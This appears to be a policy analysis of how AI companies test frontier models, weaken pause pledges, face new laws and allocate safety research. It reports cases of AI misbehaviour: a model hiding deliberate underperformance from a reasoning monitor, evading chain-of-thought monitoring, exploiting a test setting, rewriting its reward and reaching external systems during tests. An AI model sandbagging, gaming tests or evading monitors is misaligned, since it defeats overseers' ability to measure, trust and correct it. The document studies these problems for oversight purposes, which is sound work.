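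Two successful attacks are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. The other tests support a broader claim, but none settles how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI's staff had to use judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser test, for example, the sandbox that normally isolates web content was switched off. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

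The difference may come from the targets or from how much time and computing power each tester allowed. Irregular's difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, since Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges and 14% of the Easy ones. In any case, OpenAI chose the more cautious designation when its outside tester had weaker evidence. It would probably have made the same decision without the public benchmarks.

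### How the designation limited access

Because of the designation, OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's most dangerous skills, though it still sold the model. Ordinary users get a version that refuses most offensive security work. Approved security professionals can apply for a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write code proving that a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those that companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI also added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while it uses software tools, and can pause or end the conversation.

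In November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, and rated it Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A Critical rating is partly a selling point for customers like these, so a company may have commercial reasons to give a high rating as well as reasons to avoid one. This makes the rating harder to interpret as evidence of caution.

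### When a test can no longer rule out danger

Suppose experts believe that anyone able to build a certain weapon would get at least 60 of 100 test questions right. A model that scores 20 probably lacks the ability, but one that scores 98 may have it or may only be good at answering questions. So the test is mainly useful for ruling the ability out, and it can't rule it out once every new model scores 98. A company then has to treat the model as dangerous, build a harder test, or rely on expert judgement.

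OpenAI has done all three. It dropped two older cybersecurity tests because recent models had saturated them, and ExploitBench has now reached the same point. Its biology tests are in a similar state. OpenAI compares scores on the four tests of help for novices with thresholds based on experts' results:

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
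| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes the tacit-knowledge threshold only if OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. This test becomes less informative as safety training makes models refuse more questions. OpenAI thinks the last two tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and accepts that laboratory studies with real people might later justify a lower rating.

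For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three harder tests based on unpublished experimental results and kept an older one. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI admits that the thresholds for the new tests are difficult to set, and it chose them provisionally after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Expert judgement therefore affects the result even when a company reports a score and a threshold.

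A low score is reassuring only if the test works. In a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, the model looked among five candidates for proteins that would bind to a target. Only one candidate in each task was right, which the model wasn't supposed to know, but some early versions inferred it from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Picking one candidate at random should be right about a fifth of the time, yet Astra scored 0% and Sol scored 7.6%. The scores probably reflect how the models answered as much as what they knew about proteins.

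A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to hide its deliberate underperformance on WMDP, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. This weakens the argument that a low score shows a dangerous ability is absent, though it doesn't suggest that Astra's other low scores were faked, since Astra underperformed only when told to.

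### How Anthropic judges its newest models

Anthropic relies on judgement even more openly. Its biological and chemical rules distinguish CB-1 models, which could help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon, from CB-2 models, which could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic decided "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5, released later that month, had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

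Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. They are the same model with different safeguards, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that only verified organisations can use Mythos. The system card describes an exercise in which people used the model for difficult scientific tasks. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5.

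Anthropic nevertheless kept the model below CB-2. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the originality of its ideas and cited research that was only loosely relevant. This explanation is more useful than a score because readers learn which weaknesses the decision depends on and can look for them in the next model. But Anthropic decides which weaknesses count. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

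Thezvi is more critical of Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. In its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had said that its own measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. But the non-profit testing group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, which can't rule out a doubling. However, METR's figure was for a newer internal model, so thezvi's objection depends on his belief that Mythos 5.2 has similar abilities.

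### The retreat from pause pledges

Companies have also changed what their frameworks require when a model looks dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, and on published plans for future safety work. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

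Other companies have taken steps similar to Anthropic's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pause commitments.

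The case for such exceptions is that a company that stops alone may protect nobody. If a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later, the public faces the same danger, and the company that stopped has less money for safety research and less influence over what other companies do. A promise to stop whatever rivals do could therefore make matters worse.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their objection is still a good one, because if each company makes its pause depend on its competitors' behaviour, every company in a close race can use the others as a reason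 to continue. An exception for competition would do less damage if companies agreed to stop together and someone could verify that they had stopped.

Weaker pledges haven't made the frameworks meaningless. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development in August, while its competitors were releasing new models. But the company had just suffered a serious security incident, so the delay doesn't show what the framework would have achieved otherwise.

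The Risk Reports also let Anthropic respond to evidence that no benchmark would capture. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests had created uncertainty. A rule based only on test scores would probably not have accounted for these incidents. But a company can also lower such an estimate without outsiders being able to point to a broken rule.

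### What the law requires

Laws make some of these promises harder to abandon, but the three main sets of rules for advanced models let companies choose their benchmarks.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named benchmark | None | None | None |
| Evaluation | Up-to-date tests of specified severe risks, usually with outside evaluators | The company's own assessment of catastrophic risks | The company's own assessment of catastrophic risks |
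| Framework | Written and sent to the EU's AI Office | Published | Published |
| Outside audit of the company | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Position in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026, through the AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code comes closest to regulating the tests themselves. It is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They can choose from methods such as question sets, red-teaming and studies with human participants. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless their model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. They report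 the results to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if this is needed to deal with the risks.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

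In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The company still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so in this case the law mostly gave legal weight to a system the company had already designed.

Legislators have good reasons not to name a benchmark in law. If a law had required a particular score on ExploitBench in early 2026, Astra's perfect result would have made the requirement useless for comparing later models, and companies would have had a strong incentive to train for the test. But a law that holds companies to their own frameworks could encourage them to write vaguer ones, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to stop at a precise threshold than a promise to weigh all the evidence. There is no direct evidence that legal enforcement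 caused the recent retreats.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For Astra, the claim might be that ordinary users can't use the model to attack important systems. The argument would depend on showing that the model refuses most dangerous requests, that a monitor catches most of the rest, and that OpenAI can identify people who keep trying.

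On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, so 8.5% get through. If the monitor misses one in ten attacks and the two safeguards fail independently, 0.85% of attacks succeed. But if the same trick works on both, the figure could be close to 8.5%. Even at 0.85%, someone who makes 100 separate attempts would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

Unlike a benchmark score, a safety case gives a company reason to investigate whether its safeguards fail together, because the case's conclusion depends on whether they do. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological weapons separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents its safeguards as layers for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal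 use, and further protections after release.

OpenAI also prepares an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to make its recommendation. The public gets only a summary, because the full report contains information that could help attackers. The report is close to a safety case, but outsiders can't check whether its full argument holds.

One part of the argument became weaker with Astra. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could control this reasoning much better than Sol, following constraints on how to write it in 93% of cases compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that the model had evaded monitors mostly when told to and was better behaved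 overall. That may be a reasonable decision, but a good safety case would specify how much worse monitoring would have to become before OpenAI decided against release.

Safety cases could easily become a formality. Their writers usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may collect evidence to support a decision executives have already made. A long document that describes many layers of protection can look convincing even if every layer depends on the same doubtful assumption. Paying a separate team to attack the argument, and publishing the team's strongest objection, would help.

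### Independent audits

An audit can cover the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts check companies' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, decision records and the allocation of computing power. They could therefore observe a laboratory's safety priorities directly, which no public benchmark allows. A company expecting such an audit would have a reason to keep its promises about staff and computing power, as well as to improve its scores.

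Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access and a broader view of the organisation, and the researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible.

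The UK institute's work on Astra shows the limits of current practice. The institute had too little time for a deep analysis and could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra could be monitored reliably overall. A company could truthfully report that a government body had tested its model, and readers might not realise how much the testing left out.

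Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and let their findings expire when a model changes. These protections are sensible, although several of the researchers work for organisations that test AI systems and might benefit from more demand for audits.

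### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators usually have access to a model for a short time before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which announced the company's first release after the essay, names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. Such testing is useful, but companies were already doing it. An embedded evaluator would stay long enough to see which warnings managers ignored, which tests they dropped and whether a launch date changed a decision. Embedding evaluators would also reward companies for good conduct between releases,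 when nobody is publishing scores.

METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research suggests what inside access can achieve. Outsiders could not have made that estimate from a public benchmark, and thezvi used it to challenge Anthropic's conclusion. But evaluators who depend on a company for access may become reluctant to criticise it, especially if they work beside its staff every day. The company could also limit what they see or require them to get its approval before publishing.

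If embedded evaluators could only advise in private, a company could advertise their presence and ignore their advice. To prevent that, the company would have to agree in advance that evaluators may publish their objections, that it can't remove them for doing so, and that it must answer a serious objection before it releases the model.

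## Whether measurable testing displaces long-horizon risk analysis

An embedded evaluator could see whether a laboratory had moved people from research on future risks to work on benchmark scores. Outsiders without that access have to rely on the papers companies publish, the grades reviewers give them, the little they disclose about staff and money, and the changes they announce after an accident.

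### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assigned each of 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 to the category that fitted it best. All the papers concerned technical ways to make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

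| Area of research | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Improving behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gain power | 3 |
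| Honesty | Making a model report what it believes | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | Creating a small example of deception or another fault in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do | 0 |

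These proportions don't suggest that the laboratories prioritized benchmark scores. No leaderboard ranked companies by how well they understood their models' inner workings, yet the laboratories published more than twice as many papers on interpretability as on safety evaluations. But the count may understate work on testing, because companies report many test results in system cards rather than papers. It also leaves out research on everyday harms such as offensive language, which many public benchmarks measure, so it can't show whether that research took staff from work on severe risks.

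Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research benefits companies' reputations, regulatory compliance, and products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies people rate highly, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more helpful. Companies had less reason to study debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, because it was not ready for use. Research on power-seeking earned little public credit because most of the danger lies in future systems, and limiting how hard an agent pursues its goals could make it less valuable to customers. Long-horizon work could therefore be scarce even without public safety benchmarks.

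Interpretability is harder to explain commercially. Customers hardly notice it, although it may impress researchers whom a company wants to hire. Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than general corporate incentives. (They give the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another, but Anthropic wrote most of them either way.)

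*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, makes almost the opposite complaint to the displacement claim. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect harms from products already in use, and blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They used keyword searches and language models to identify 1,178 safety or reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while their research on bias declined.

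Their best-known figure is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527, after dividing the credit for jointly written papers), not just their safety papers. It also comes from a keyword search, which would miss papers that used other words. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% compared with 12%.

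Alignment papers and testing papers both increased, but this is only weak evidence that testing didn't take researchers away from alignment. Alignment research might have grown faster without the tests. Strauss and colleagues also define alignment very broadly, including work that makes a chatbot more helpful as well as work on deception and power-seeking, so a laboratory could publish more alignment papers every year while studying future risks less. Their testing category is just as broad, covering both ordinary benchmarks and tests for severe risks.

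The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives a narrower and more recent count. It includes only research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned models, and leaves out model cards and papers on hallucination.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
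| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Across the other five companies, the total nearly doubled in 2024, barely changed in 2025, and was on course for about 58 in 2026. These figures show no sign of a decline in research on extreme risks. However, the project AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff continued it, possibly using slightly different standards. The list also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which may account for some of the growth.

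Google DeepMind's count fell from 13 to 9 in two years, but this may reflect a change in publishing rather than displacement. Strauss and colleagues found that the company's output of generative AI papers of every kind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a report that it might be publishing less for competitive reasons. A company can keep the same people on a problem and stop publishing their work. Google's seven papers in the first five months of 2026 also suggest that the decline may have ended.

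The field's rapid growth makes a subject's share of papers hard to interpret. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 papers accepted at ten research venues from 2020 to 2025. Over that period, the number accepted at NeurIPS rose from 1,898 to 5,286. If a subject's share of NeurIPS papers had fallen from 5% to 3%, the number of papers on it would still have risen from about 95 to 159. Counts by venue and year also can't show what any one laboratory chose to study.

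Following individual researchers would be a better test. Papers list their authors, so one could check whether people who had written about deception or power-seeking later switched to benchmarks, and whether they did so soon after their employer did badly in a ranking. This would still miss unpublished work and would not show how much computing power each project received.

### Grades for current harms and existential safety

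In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, every company's grade for existential safety was its lowest or tied for its lowest. The table compares these grades with those for current harms, which depend partly on public benchmarks, and for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ |
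| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The best grade any company received for existential safety was a D+. The Future of Life Institute writes that no company scored above a C-, which is true but makes the results sound better than they were.

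Anthropic's B- in the first domain and D+ in the second don't necessarily show that it has neglected the less measurable problem, because the two domains have very different requirements. Much of the first concerns how a company's present products behave. An A in the second requires an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards against losing control of an AI system. The institute found no public plan with such safeguards from any company, and probably nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one.

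More research might not raise a laboratory's grade much either. Anthropic has 46 papers on the institute's list, more than any other company, but still received a D+. One reviewer considered its plans sensible but "entirely inadequate". Another argued against relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding a dangerous goal inside a model doesn't remove it. Another objection was that alignment shouldn't be the main strategy, because some of the largest harms so far involve models that comply too readily with their users. A reviewer who holds these views could give a poor grade to a laboratory that had just doubled its alignment and interpretability teams.

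Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades on both current harms and existential safety. If companies did well on current harms by neglecting existential safety, those with the best grades on one would tend to have the worst on the other. Benchmark scores and research on extreme risks also tend to go together. The four companies with no papers on extreme risks averaged 0.87 or less on HELM Safety, while Alibaba, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all had some, averaged at least 0.87. Richer or more concerned companies may simply do more of everything, so these comparisons can't rule out a trade-off within a single company. But they make it unlikely that benchmark work is the main reason some companies do so little about extreme risks.

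Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms and an F for both existential safety and risk assessment. The F for risk assessment suggests that they neglected severe risks even where tests for them exist, so their higher grade for current harms may not mean that measurable testing displaced long-horizon risk analysis.

The leading companies skip some measurable work too. Human uplift studies produce numbers about severe risks, yet the reviewers found that no company had run one on its flagship model covered by the index. Such studies require volunteers, supervision and time, whereas a company can run a set of prompts automatically. These demands may explain some of the neglect that people attribute to a lack of measurability.

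One edition of the index can't show a change over time. The displacement claim would be more plausible if a company's grade for existential safety fell as its grade for current harms rose between editions that used the same standards and reviewers. The last two editions used different indicators and reviewers, so their grades aren't cleanly comparable.

The institute may also draw companies' attention to existential safety by grading it. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". But Tegmark has an obvious reason to believe in the project, and a company can answer a question about controlling future AI without assigning anyone to the problem.

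### Staff, money and computing power

Staffing figures would be much better evidence than papers or grades. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams, give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each, and distinguish immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention, from more fundamental research, such as interpretability. Complete answers over several years would come close to showing whether displacement happens.

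Only Z.ai gave a safety staff count in the survey. Its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety. Nothing in the survey suggests that Z.ai ever had a separate group studying future risks, so it seems to have lacked such a group from the start rather than to have lost one to testing. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including interpretability, automated alignment research, dangerous-capability evaluations and work against scheming. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for severe risks. Neither company gave team sizes, so their lists don't show how staff are divided among the teams or whether people have moved from one to another.

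No public figures show how any laboratory divides its safety budget or computing power between benchmark work and long-horizon research. The best-known promise about computing power came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 pledged a fifth of what it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

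Leike's account supports the view that something displaced long-horizon research at OpenAI, but he blamed products rather than benchmarks. It is also one person's account, and people who leave a company unhappy are more likely to explain why they left than people who leave happy. But he could see decisions that outsiders can't, and OpenAI could have answered his specific complaint with figures.

Strauss and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's change from a pure research laboratory to the home of Gemini, Google's main AI product, and report that companies have generally moved researchers closer to product teams. Commercial pressure could increase benchmark work and reduce long-horizon work at the same time, because a company preparing a launch needs results to show customers and has less patience for research that may not pay off for years. This could easily be mistaken for displacement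 by benchmarks, but the pressure would remain if the benchmarks were removed.

Companies disclose more about the money they give to outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year through a safety research fund whose priorities include interpretability and supervising very capable models. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. It also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, which attracted more than 1,000 applications. Across these two programmes, OpenAI committed more to research on misaligned AI than to research on a harm its users already face.

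The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend far more. It has promised $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 it committed to investing at least the first $1 billion within a year. AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, so the total doesn't show whether testing or research will receive more money.

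These grants count against the idea that companies pay only for work that raises their scores. They are weaker evidence about displacement, because a company could fund alignment research at a university and still move its own alignment researchers to benchmark work before a launch. Anthropic also pays outside safety researchers through a fellowship programme, but the institute found no dedicated safety grants from the other six companies in the index.

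### What moved resources in 2026

Accidents have shifted AI laboratories' resources more visibly than any public benchmark score has. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached external systems during tests, and both companies then paused some training. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

No shift of comparable size can be traced to a benchmark. The closest candidate is xAI's improvement on HarmBench, but the scandal over Grok's sexual images could also explain the improvement, and nobody outside xAI knows how many people worked on it. A developer might need only a few people to train a model to refuse more of a familiar kind of request, but securing a company's computer systems takes many.

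The comparison between staff transfers after accidents and those prompted by benchmarks probably exaggerates the difference, because companies have good reasons to publicise their response to an accident. Customers and governments want to know what they have done, and assigning a large number of engineers sounds reassuring. A company that moved ten people to improve its leaderboard position would have no reason to announce it, and might find the news embarrassing. Benchmarks could therefore cause many small transfers that never become public, but former employees would probably have mentioned large ones.

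The effect of Anthropic's transfer on long-horizon research depends on what the engineers were working on before. If they had been building products, the company increased its total effort on safety and security. If some had been studying the risks of future models, the accidents displaced that work, at least for a while. Better security could also help long-horizon safety, because a company that can contain its current models will be better prepared to contain more capable ones.

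The accidents also changed which risks count as long-horizon. Before 2026, laboratories had little outcome data on AI agents that left their assigned environment and attacked someone else's systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI based its forbidden-target test on that case. Some of the resources that appear to have moved to measurable testing may therefore still have addressed the same danger, which had become measurable.

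Lawsuits may also influence priorities. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say its chatbot encouraged. OpenAI has since added simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional dependence to its standard pre-release tests. It told the Future of Life Institute that these tests can reveal problems that emerge only after many messages, and that they helped where older tests had become saturated. This sequence doesn't prove that the lawsuits led to the tests, but a death and a court case would give executives a stronger reason to act than a slightly better benchmark score.

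Setting priorities in response to accidents favours risks that have already hurt somebody or come close, and overlooks dangers that would give no warning. A laboratory could respond well to every accident and still neglect the most severe long-horizon risks, even if benchmarks played no part in that neglect.

### Long-horizon work that no ranking demanded

Laboratories have also worked on future risks when no public score rewarded them for it. All 80 papers in Delaney and colleagues' sample appeared before the Future of Life Institute published its first index. They included 19 on interpretability and a handful on power-seeking, honesty and safety by design. A company that cared only about public rankings would have had little reason to write them.

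Delaney and colleagues thought that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly without funding from governments, universities or donors, because companies had few incentives to study them. The forecast now looks too pessimistic for model organisms. By 2026, Anthropic was paying and mentoring outside researchers for four months at a time to work on subjects that included model organisms. Anthropic and OpenAI also supplied mentors in control, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. The forecast may still hold for multi-agent safety, which is missing from Anthropic's list of mentoring subjects and from the teams that OpenAI named.

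OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. A leading reasoning model reads each agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company if the agent seems to be acting against its user's wishes or breaking security rules. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills might succeed if it tried to escape or sabotage research. The institute gives credit for internal monitoring, so OpenAI is under some outside pressure to do it. But the monitor uses a lot of computing power and wouldn't raise OpenAI's score on HELM Safety or AILuminate.

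In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a small part of the reward used to train some released models had accidentally depended on their written reasoning, which could teach models to hide their actual reasoning. OpenAI corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. No leaderboard measured this problem, and a company concerned only with appearances would probably not have disclosed it. OpenAI has also published research on training agents to report their own misbehaviour and on finding unexpected misalignment in real use.

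These examples show that benchmarks have not driven out long-horizon work, but they can't show how much of it there would be without benchmarks. Most of the details come from the companies themselves. The examples also come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose founders had said that reducing large-scale AI risks was important to them. A new competitor without that history might respond much more strongly to public scores.

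### Turning a future risk into a test

Tests have sometimes helped long-horizon research get started. For years, the case that advanced AI might seek power rested mainly on philosophical arguments. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and influence, so a capable system might try to get them even if nobody asked it to. Delaney and colleagues describe how researchers then looked for signs of power-seeking in existing models. MACHIAVELLI, a public benchmark, measures it in text adventure games. In a separate experiment, a model tried to rewrite the program that determined its reward.

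Such results don't establish how a future system would behave, but researchers can use them to compare methods for reducing the behaviour, and they give sceptics something more definite to dispute than an argument about hypothetical machines. Someone who builds a test of power-seeking is doing both measurable and long-horizon work, so the two need not compete for that person's time.

Companies can also adopt firmer rules about a future risk once there is something to measure. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, the danger that a model might reason its way round human oversight used to be an exploratory subject. In April 2026, the company gave "stealth and situational awareness" its own threshold as an early warning. If a model reaches it, Google will assess the risks of using the model internally for high-stakes work and, if the remaining risk is unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring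 the model's reasoning. A team that wants staff or computing power to work on this problem can now cite this rule.

The clearest documented case of measurability changing long-horizon research also comes from Google DeepMind. In December 2025, its interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would use more proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that stand in for the real one and let researchers measure their progress. For example, researchers can train a model to keep a secret they chose, then score an interpretability tool on whether it reveals that secret.

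The team had sensible reasons for the change. It judged that partial understanding of a model had already proved useful, such as for uncovering hidden goals, and that recent advances in AI had made better proxy tasks possible. Without such tasks, a group can spend years on a theory of a model's inner workings and never find out whether it would help detect a dangerous model.

But the change also has drawbacks. Secrets that researchers plant may be easier to find than those a model develops during ordinary training, so a team that judges its tools by planted secrets could become very good at finding those and little better at finding the other kind. The team also has less reason now to spend time on work that doesn't suit a proxy task, including the attempt at a full explanation. This is a real shift towards measurable work within long-horizon research. It is poor evidence that public benchmarks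 displace such research, because the team says its priority is still to make sure advanced AI goes well, and it didn't give public rankings as a reason for the change.
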